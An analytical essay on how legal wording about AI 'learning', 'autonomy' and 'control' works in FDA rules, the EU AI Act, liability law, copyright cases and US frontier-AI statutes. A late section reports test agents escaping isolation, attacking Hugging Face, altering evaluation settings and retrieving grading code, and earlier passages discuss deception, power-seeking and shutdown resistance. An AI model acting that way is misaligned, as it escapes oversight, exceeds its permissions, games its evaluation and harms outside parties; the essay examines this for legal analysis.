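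The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. It was a discussion paper, published in April 2019, that invited comments and was not binding. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior by a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one answer in May and another in June. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random is neither locked nor adaptive under these definitions, because its answers vary although its stored numbers stay the same.

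The officials also split adaptation into two stages. First the algorithm "learns" how it should change, for example from new cases. Then, in the "update", the new version goes into use. This was the most useful idea in the paper, because only the update reaches patients. A firm can retrain a model without affecting anybody's diagnosis until it releases the new version, so the regulator needs to control only the release.

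The FDA's solution was a change plan that the maker submits with its first application. One part describes what the maker expects the algorithm to become, and the other describes how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the algorithm. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. But a plan could not turn a program that follows the healing of scars into one that diagnoses melanoma, because a mistake about melanoma is far more dangerous.

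Congress wrote change plans into law in December 2022 but dropped the word "learning". The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* refers only to "planned changes that may be made to the device" and mentions neither AI nor algorithms, so the maker of an insulin pump could use a change plan to replace one battery with another. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a firm cannot sell a poor product on the promise that it will improve.

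The word "learning" came back in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance that the agency finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The guidance uses "continuous learning" to mean that software carries out changes automatically, while a "manual" change needs some human action or decision. A plan can include both kinds. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that, for automatic changes, the maker should set limits and state how often the changes will happen. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the maker should also specify whether a change goes to every copy or only to some.

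Regulators began this work because of devices that keep learning by themselves, but in December 2024 the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that all the AI devices on the market were locked. The plans were therefore most immediately useful to firms that retrain a locked model and release a new locked version. Regulators came to believe they had a new problem because of the word "learning", but their rule covers change in general, which is probably why it is a good rule.

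### A scan reader that updates every month

Suppose a firm sells a program that marks possible lung cancers on adults' chest scans. Before applying to the FDA, the firm tests it on 1,000 scans that it never uses for training, 200 with cancer and 800 without. The program finds 180 of the cancers and raises 120 false alarms. The firm plans to retrain the program every month and send the new version to all its customers, provided that it does at least as well on both counts. The FDA accepts the plan, and a European assessor approves it under the AI Act.

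| Month | What the firm wants to release | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A version that finds 184 cancers with 110 false alarms | It may release the version, and must document the change. | No new assessment, because the plan covered the change |
| February | A version that finds 188 cancers with 150 false alarms | The version fails the plan's test, so the firm probably needs a new authorization. | A new assessment if the extra false alarms affect compliance |
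| March | A version that also reads children's scans | The plan does not mention children, so the firm needs a new authorization. | A new assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |
| April | Copies that retrain themselves on each hospital's own scans | The plan covered one version for everybody, so the firm probably needs a new authorization. | A new assessment if the change affects compliance |

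A doctor might well prefer the February version, which finds eight more cancers but raises thirty more false alarms. The firm still has to ask the FDA. According to the agency, a departure from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which can lead to seizure or a court order.

A badly written plan could also let a program get worse by small steps. If the firm compared each monthly version only with the one before, and allowed one more missed cancer each time, the program could miss twelve more cancers after a year without breaking its plan. Congress foresaw a similar problem when new devices are compared with older ones. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device, and the statute allows comparison only with the version of that device that the FDA cleared, before any changes under a plan.

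### Continued learning in the AI Act

Continued learning does not affect whether the AI Act covers a program, but it matters to the duties for high-risk systems, which will include many AI medical devices. The 2026 reform postponed the date when those duties start to apply. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under the same article, if a system "continues to learn", changes that the maker determined in advance do not count as substantial.

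That addition hardly matters, because the definition already excludes all planned changes. A firm that retrains its program by hand is treated the same as one whose program retrains itself. The drafters seem to have been wary of the word "learn", since the recital puts it in quotation marks and explains it as automatically adapting how functions are carried out.

The word "learning" has more legal effect in Article 15, which requires makers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops. Suppose the scan reader retrains itself on radiologists' final diagnoses. If the radiologists tend to accept its suggestions, a cancer it overlooked is recorded as a healthy lung, and the next version trains on that record and overlooks similar cancers with more confidence. The same thing happens if an employee retrains the program on those records once a month. Under the recital's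 explanation, this requirement might not apply to that firm, although a regulator could still rely on the Act's general requirements on data and accuracy. This is one of the few places where the word "learning" may have made a safety rule narrower than it ought to be.

### Who pays when the program has changed?

Suppose the firm releases the February version despite the plan. That version raises a false alarm, and the patient has an unnecessary biopsy that punctures her lung.

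In the United States she could sue the firm for carelessness or for a defective product, and perhaps the hospital as well. For devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest procedure, federal law blocks many such lawsuits against the maker. Nathan Brown, a lawyer who advises on FDA matters, told Bloomberg Law that this protection should extend to continuously learning devices as long as the changes stay within the approval, because the agency would be approving the method as well as the machine. John Sullivan, who defends manufacturers, called it an "open question" what would happen if the changes went further. The February version did go further than its plan. But a program like this one would often have taken the FDA's lighter procedure, which gives the maker much less protection.

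In Europe her position depends on when the product reached the market. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces the directive of 1985 and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It names software as a product, which ends an old argument. Liability for defects remains strict. Three changes bear on a machine that learns:

- A court that decides whether a product is defective must take into account any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features after sale.
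- A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect came from an update, or a missing safety update, within its control.
- Courts presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

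The patient has a strong claim, because the firm sent out the version itself and had its own test results to warn it. The April version, which retrains itself in each hospital, is a harder case, because the firm might say it never saw the numbers its customer's copy ended up with. The drafters answered this in a recital stating that a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this behavior causes. If the hospital substantially altered the program without the firm's involvement, the hospital could itself count as the manufacturer.

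Under the directive, the maker of an unpredictable machine is liable for having sold it. This is close to what Nevejans recommended in 2016 for a robot that several shops had taught in turn, and it closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

A patient whose cancer the January version missed might still get nothing, because even a good program misses some cancers and a single miss does not prove a defect. Governments may also let makers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, an argument that suits unpredictable software. But the word "learn" matters little even here. If the drafters had mentioned only updates and control, the firm would still be liable for the February version. The reference to learning mainly stops the maker of the April version from arguing that the program did it alone.

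### Is training like reading?

A student can borrow a hundred novels, work out from them how to build a plot, and publish a novel of her own without owing the other novelists anything. Copyright protects the way an author expressed something, and does not protect ideas, facts or style. Defenders of AI companies argue that a model does what the student did. One can write out the argument as follows:

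1. Anyone who has lawfully obtained a book may learn from it and write something new without the author's permission.
2. A model that trains on a book learns from it.
3. Therefore a company that has lawfully obtained a book may train a model on it without the author's permission.

As in the argument that an autonomous car answers for its own choices, the two premises use one word in different senses. But the legal difficulty is simpler than the question of whether a model understands novels. Copyright controls copying, and a company has to copy the whole text onto its computers before it can fit a model to it, while the student reads without making a copy.

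In the United States, the company therefore needs a defense called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work), the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Comparing the machine to a human reader can influence how judges see the purpose, because learning sounds new and harmless. It can also influence how they see the market effect, because few people think a novelist can object to competition from writers who learned by reading her books.

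The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison in a May 2025 report. It argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training starts from perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. It also observed that learning does not excuse every kind of copying even for humans, since a student may not copy a whole library to educate herself. The second point is stronger because it would hold even if models learned exactly as people do. The office concluded that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

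Companies can also defend training without comparing the machine to a human reader. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine that showed only short passages, and Google did not have to claim that the search engine read them.

### Two judges in California

The comparison had its greatest success in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a central library. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that building the pirated library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), written by a critic of strict copyright, praised the distinction as nuanced.

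Alsup compared the model with a reader who hopes to become a writer. When the authors objected that it would flood the market with competing books, he replied that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well". Without this comparison, he would have needed some other answer to the worry about competition. His ruling on the pirated library also fits the comparison, since a reader who steals a book still owes the bookshop for it. It also helped Anthropic that the authors did not allege that its chatbot had ever given users copies of their books.

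Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars over its library of pirated books, or about 3,000 dollars for each of nearly 500,000 books, and the settlement won approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Mills is misleading in calling the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, because Alsup had already decided the training claim in Anthropic's favor, and the trial the company avoided would have been about the library.

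Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal district. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria wrote that using books to teach children to write was "not remotely like" using them to build a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. He thought those works could harm the market for an author's books even if none of them copied the books, and that in many cases training without permission would be unlawful.

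Meta won even though Chhabria rejected the comparison with a reader. The authors had offered almost no evidence that Llama was hurting or would hurt their sales, and experts could not get it to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books. Meta had also used pirate sites, but Chhabria treated the downloading as a step towards training. Alsup had treated the library as a separate use, which left the company in his case facing a trial even though he accepted that comparison. The outcomes depended on what each company had kept and what each group of authors had proved.

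### The headnotes case

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the argument about learning grew weaker as the case went on. Ross, a start-up, wanted to sell a search engine for court decisions. It trained the search engine partly on legal questions and answers that contractors had based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes.

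In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas thought a jury might have to decide what Ross's program had done with Westlaw's headnotes. The use might be transformative if the program had only studied their language patterns to learn how to find passages in judges' opinions, but probably not if Ross had used them to reproduce the editors' creative work. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a jury. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that the use was not transformative because Ross had taken the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw. How the program had learned no longer mattered much once the judge focused on the product Ross wanted to sell.

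On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for protection, and Ross had hoped to compete directly by using them for a very similar purpose. The court's opening summary relies on this competition between the two companies. Mills reports a wider holding, that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging.

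How far the decision reaches is unclear. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross indicated in October that it would ask for a new hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026).

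### When a model has memorized a song

Nobody can work out the original three trips from the taxi firm's rule of three minutes per kilometer. But a model with billions of internal numbers can sometimes reproduce a text from its training data word for word, especially one that appeared there many times. Engineers call this memorization, another word taken from human life.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced, sometimes with errors, in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular texts and that the numbers inside them only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled largely for GEMA. The judges found that the output matched the lyrics too closely for coincidence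 and concluded that the lyrics were in the model. Under EU law a copy can take any form, so it did not matter to the court that this one existed only as numbers that determine which word is likely to come next.

German law allows people to copy works to analyze text and data. The judges accepted that this exception can cover the copying that prepares a training set, but they held that keeping the songs in the model goes beyond analysis. They also held OpenAI responsible for the output, because the users had typed only simple requests. The judgment was not final when the court announced it.

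The judges asked whether somebody could get the lyrics back out, so their ruling would stand if "memorized" were replaced with "stored in recoverable form". If they had taken "memorized" as literally as the defenders of training take "learned", they would have had to rule for OpenAI, because a person who memorizes a song has not made a copy of it in the legal sense.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result about pictures in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it was not, because the finished model did not store any of them, and she described its numbers as the product of patterns learned in training. Like the Munich ruling, hers followed from the evidence about storage, not from the argument that the model had learned.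 Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain, so the judge did not decide whether British law allows training on copyrighted pictures.

### What the New York court has to decide

By early November 2026, American courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The next major ruling may come from New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI in combined cases before Judge Sidney Stein. Allies of both sides are trying to influence the ruling. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the litigation the most important opportunity so far to resolve the matter and argues that training is fair use.

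The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Judge Stein in late October that training has no transformative purpose, that markets for licensing training data already exist, and that companies should not benefit from knowingly using pirated copies. It also argued that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that the Google Books ruling, from the appeals court above Judge Stein's, concerned a different kind of use.

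Little in this brief's outline depends on whether a model learns as people do. The newspapers allege that ChatGPT reproduced their articles almost word for word, which the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim about Anthropic's chatbot. If Judge Stein finds that ChatGPT did so often enough to replace subscriptions, comparing it to a human reader will help OpenAI very little, because a person who recited whole newspaper articles to paying customers would infringe copyright too.

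## Which words brought loss of human control into legislation?

Medical regulators and copyright judges mostly deal with models that do roughly what their makers built them to do. The law has more difficulty with a model that escapes its developer's control, because nobody supplied it for that purpose and no official approved it. Legislators began to write rules about this risk between 2023 and 2026. Those rules relied less on "autonomy" than on plainer words such as "control", "oversight" and "evading".

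### From intended purpose to general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act tied most duties to a product's intended purpose, the use for which its maker supplies it. A program for ranking job applicants was high-risk, but one that used the same technique to sort holiday photographs was not. European law treats toys and elevators in much the same way, and the approach works well for products with one use.

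A language model can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for such general-purpose AI models, so a developer that sold one simply for "producing text" would have had almost no duties. A firm that built an applicant-ranking tool on the model would have had duties, although only the developer knew how the model had been trained.

A system's intended purpose is an even worse guide to loss of control. The Act also considers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses that may result from human behavior or from interaction with other systems. A landlord who uses the ranking tool to choose tenants is misusing it. But if a model copies itself to another company's server, there may be no user to blame or use to assess.

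Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, add that an AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, and argue that this makes those steps "inherently unforeseeable" to the developer. That goes too far, because a developer who gives an agent permission to delete files can foresee that it will sometimes delete the wrong one, even without knowing which file it will open next. Osmond and Jego are right that an assessor can learn little about the steps an agent may take from a fixed purpose such as "office assistant".

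The EU added rules for general-purpose AI in stages. The Council's text of November 25, 2022 put "autonomy" and "infers" into the definition of AI and included a short section on general-purpose systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", and the final Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which applies whatever the model is for. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

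The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and Annex XIII lists what it should consider, such as a model's size, training data and number of users. One of the seven criteria concerns tests of what the model can do, including its "level of autonomy" and the tools it has access to. Recital 110 also lists autonomy and access to tools among the influences on systemic risk.

"Autonomy" has more effect in Annex XIII than in Article 3(1), where the threshold is so low that even a pocket calculator meets it. In the annex, more autonomy is a reason for stricter rules, and the word clearly has its technical sense. But the annex doesn't set a threshold for autonomy, and the presumption based on training computation covers the largest models before anybody has measured theirs.

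Recital 110 also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital creates no duty, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turned this one into guidance developers could follow. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

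Signatories to the code whose models pose systemic risk must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition describes what people can no longer do, not the model's mind, so it would cover an intelligent model that resists its operators and also an unintelligent one that nobody can switch off because it runs on a million strangers' computers.

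The code does list possible sources of the danger in very human terms, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. These words are more defensible than "judgment" in South Korea's definition of AI, because testers can define each of them in a measurable way. For instance, they can order a model to shut down a hundred times and count how often it avoids shutting down.

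### What the American states wrote

In 2024, a committee analysis for the California Assembly recommended SB 1047, an AI safety bill, as a framework for overseeing AI given the risk of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", which, according to the analysis, might lead to human extinction. The bill would have required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of great harm. The governor vetoed it.

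Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mentions autonomy once, in a definition of "artificial intelligence model" that borrows from the OECD. The word has no effect there because the duties apply only to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. "Loss of control" appears in the legislature's findings, next to hacking and biological attacks.

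The operative term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage to property, in a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
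- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The clause on unsupervised conduct covers what the word "autonomous" might have covered. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* paraphrases the law as dealing with models that "autonomously execute harmful actions", but adding the word to the statute would change nothing, because the clause already refers to the absence of human oversight, which is the word's technical sense. Under the statute's wording, a court has to ask who was supervising the model and whether the supervision was meaningful, rather than how independent the model was.

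The comparison with a human criminal is odd but workable. Murder and theft require a state of mind, so the legislators tell the court to imagine that a person had done the same thing, which avoids a trial about whether a model intended to steal. If an agent moves a pensioner's savings into another account by pretending to be her bank, the condition is met, because a human who did so would be a thief. The court would still have to decide what the imagined person intended, presumably by inferring it from the conduct, as juries do with real defendants.

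"Evading" causes more difficulty, because the statute does not define it and the everyday word suggests a purpose. Suppose an engineer mistypes the command that should stop a model, and it runs all weekend. People have lost control of the model, but it has hardly evaded them in the everyday sense. The European code's definition would cover the incident if it showed that people could no longer reliably stop the model. In California, a defense lawyer could argue that a model evades control only if it works to avoid it.

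Companies with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from models that only the company's own staff use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". These companies also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Covering internal use matters because a model could work against its developer well before any customer sees it.

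New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had no clause on evading control. The earlier text covered weapons, as well as conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a human had committed it with at least gross negligence (DLA Piper, 2025). The conduct provision was broader than California's. If an unsupervised agent burned down a refinery, that might have been arson under New York's text, but arson is not one of California's four crimes.

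New York then replaced much of the act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the three kinds of conduct in the amended law, which now include evading control. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, quotes a further condition, that the model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition would make the definition of catastrophic risk refer to itself. Wiley may have joined two clauses, since Davis Polk's summary of the clause omits those words and California's law uses them in its definition of a reportable incident.

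Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which, like New York's act, takes effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes SB 315 as similar to the other two laws. The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The audits could clarify vague terms, because an outsider will have to decide what counts as adequate protection against a model that circumvents oversight.

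### Is autonomy a loop or a scale?

Osmond and Jego think that most official descriptions of AI agents get the technology wrong. They compare eleven frameworks with what AI companies tell software developers, and find four recurring errors. The frameworks include the AI Act, the OECD's principles, guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales, an academic paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Only the AI Act is binding law, and Osmond and Jego acknowledge that no major statute yet defines "agentic AI". Most of the errors therefore have no direct legal effect so far.

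The most common error is to describe AI as if it were human. New South Wales tells its officials that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn", whereas Osmond and Jego argue that a language model only predicts the next piece of text. They fear that regulators who think a machine has judgment will try to regulate that judgment and neglect what the developer controls, such as which databases the agent can open.

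Another error is to reserve "agentic" for several models working together, as the European Data Protection Supervisor and a report for the Commission do. A single model that can write to a company's database may do more damage than ten that can only message each other.

Officials also mistake stored text for learning. An agent that seems to remember last week's task has usually just received its old notes as input, as a chatbot receives earlier messages. A rule that required a new assessment whenever an agent "learned" might therefore require one when the model had not changed. But the notes can still change what the agent does, so an assessor should not ignore them.

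The remaining error, which they find in the AI Act, is to treat autonomy as a matter of levels. They say that an agent differs from a chatbot in structure. A chatbot takes a message and returns an answer. In an agent, a program runs the model in a loop. The program treats the model's output as a command, carries it out with a software tool, adds the result to the model's input and repeats until the task ends. If someone needs a meeting date, a chatbot suggests one, while an agent checks the calendars, finds a free hour and sends the invitations.

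That is a useful account of how agents work, but it doesn't show that autonomy has no degrees. Suppose the meeting agent takes 40 actions, four of which send or delete something. Its owner can require approval for all 40, for only those four, or for none. The loop is the same in each case, but the agent's autonomy differs a great deal. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step before a command runs, and an owner can remove such steps a few at a time. One can also grade an agent by what its tools can access and by how long it works alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is known for measuring the length of the tasks they can finish.

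So a legislator could use the loop to decide which systems are agents, and permissions and task length to decide how strict the duties should be. Annex XIII, which Osmond and Jego do not discuss, already pairs a model's level of autonomy with its tools. The vocabulary is hard to avoid. Osmond and Jego criticize New South Wales for writing that agents perceive and plan, but their own proposed definition describes an "autonomous computational system" that pursues goals "by autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

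Osmond and Jego also wrongly dismiss warnings about models that act against their makers' wishes. The European Data Protection Supervisor worries that agents might find new uses for personal data. Osmond and Jego answer that an agent is limited to the access its developer gave it, so the real fault would be careless access controls. But a billing agent that needs customers' email addresses could also send them advertisements without any new access. They also call the G7's warning about "self-replicating" models anthropomorphic, because a model can only write code to copy files, and a badly isolated computer would have to run it. That explanation is accurate, but some computers are badly isolated, so the danger remains.

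### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill in the US Congress describes abilities, whereas California describes conduct. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on September 3, 2026. It is meant to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. On X, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

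*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill's full text, defined superintelligence by what a system could do, without requiring it to have a mind. A system would count if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

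With the verb "match", the bill might have banned a product that had just gone on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI equal to human reasoning. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the sponsors introduced the bill on September 23, the definition required a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

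Another clause brings existing models back under the ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's capacity to deceive humans and its capacity to modify its own functions.

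Reason's charge that the bill would cover AI already in use is convincing, largely because of the sponsors' own press release. It stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list. Whether today's models "greatly accelerate" research is debatable, but it may not matter, because the bill says "automate *or* greatly accelerate". METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

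Sanders and Casar might answer that they want to stop today's frontier laboratories, but that aim fits badly with the rest of the bill. The bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules and could grant charters. If the strongest models already have forbidden characteristics, the department could charter few of them. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to help with AI research from a model that is good at writing software.

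"Deceive humans" is the loosest item on the list. It could cover even ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, because some users were misled about what it was. California's law counts deception only when a model uses it against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Still, one reason to regulate abilities is that a law that waits for bad conduct comes too late if the conduct is irreversible. The sponsors compare their penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law controls enriched uranium before anybody builds a bomb. But inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, whereas almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence. SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty because it makes developers assess the *risk* of the conduct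 it describes, so some of its duties apply before anything has happened.

The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. The present bill uses that term only once and does not define it. President Trump, who opposes international control of AI, has said he prefers to call the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reports.

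### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, they broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

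Few incidents would fit the everyday meaning of "loss of control" better than this one. The table shows how SB 53 would apply to it, assuming the agents ran on a frontier model as the law defines it.

| Wording in SB 53 | Does the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | Probably. OpenAI set up the test, but nobody seems to have supervised the attack on Hugging Face. |
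| Evading the developer's control | Probably. The agents got around their isolation. |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage | No. Nobody reported harm on that scale. |
| Reportable: unauthorized access to a model's internal numbers that causes death or injury | No. Nobody reported an injury. |
| Reportable: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No, since the harm was too small. |
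| Reportable: loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No, for lack of an injury. |
| Reportable: deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | Arguable |

OpenAI's duty to report the incident to the state within 15 days therefore depended on the last row. Secretly using a message board subverts isolation, and changing the evaluation's settings subverts the developer's controls more directly. Either act was "deceptive" if the agents hid what they were doing. The law exempts behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but this evaluation was meant to elicit hacking, so the exemption should not cover agents that deceived the people running it. A regulator would also have to show that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk.

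The clause in the vetoed 2024 bill would have fitted the attack on Hugging Face better. No user had asked the agents to carry it out, so it was "behavior other than at the request of a user", although the state would still have had to show an increased risk of great harm. The word "autonomously" in that clause would have made no difference. SB 53's list is narrower more because it requires bodily injury than because of its wording about control. The act requires the state's technology department to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident", the term for what developers must report.

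New York's act was not yet in force in July. Its wording on cyberattacks and evading control would give the same answers in the first three rows, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, even if there was no injury or deception. It would be the clearest of the three if the EU's rules already covered the model.

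SB 53's duty to publish a framework and follow it applies even if no one gets hurt. If OpenAI's framework promised to keep test agents isolated and the company failed to do so, that alone could break the law.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation concerns what the company did and should have expected. It does not address how autonomous the agents were or require the state to prove that they "evaded" anybody. A complaint that emphasized the agents' cunning might even have helped OpenAI, which could have agreed and argued that nobody foresaw the attack. AB 316 does not exclude that defense.

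METR's finding about the scoring may therefore matter more than the number of agents. Engineers have known for years that a system trained on a score may pursue the score at the expense of the task, like the cleaning robot parked in front of a clean wall. OpenAI can reply that that example gave no warning that hundreds of agents would attack another company. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, so much will depend on how broadly the judge describes the harm.

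## Does the wording change how people judge AI?

Researchers have tested whether wording changes how members of the public judge AI, mostly in online experiments. Most of the effects they found were small or inconsistent, and the clearest ones came from experiments in which different wording also implied different facts about the machine. If California's case against OpenAI reaches a jury, the lawyers may still assume that wording matters, with one saying that the agents schemed their way into Hugging Face and another that software ran in a badly configured test.

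### The same articles in two vocabularies

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles explaining language models or recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same content. The human-like version used verbs such as "thinks" and made the AI the one who acts. The plain version used verbs such as "processes" and presented the AI as a tool that people use. For example, readers of the human-like version were told that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plain version were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

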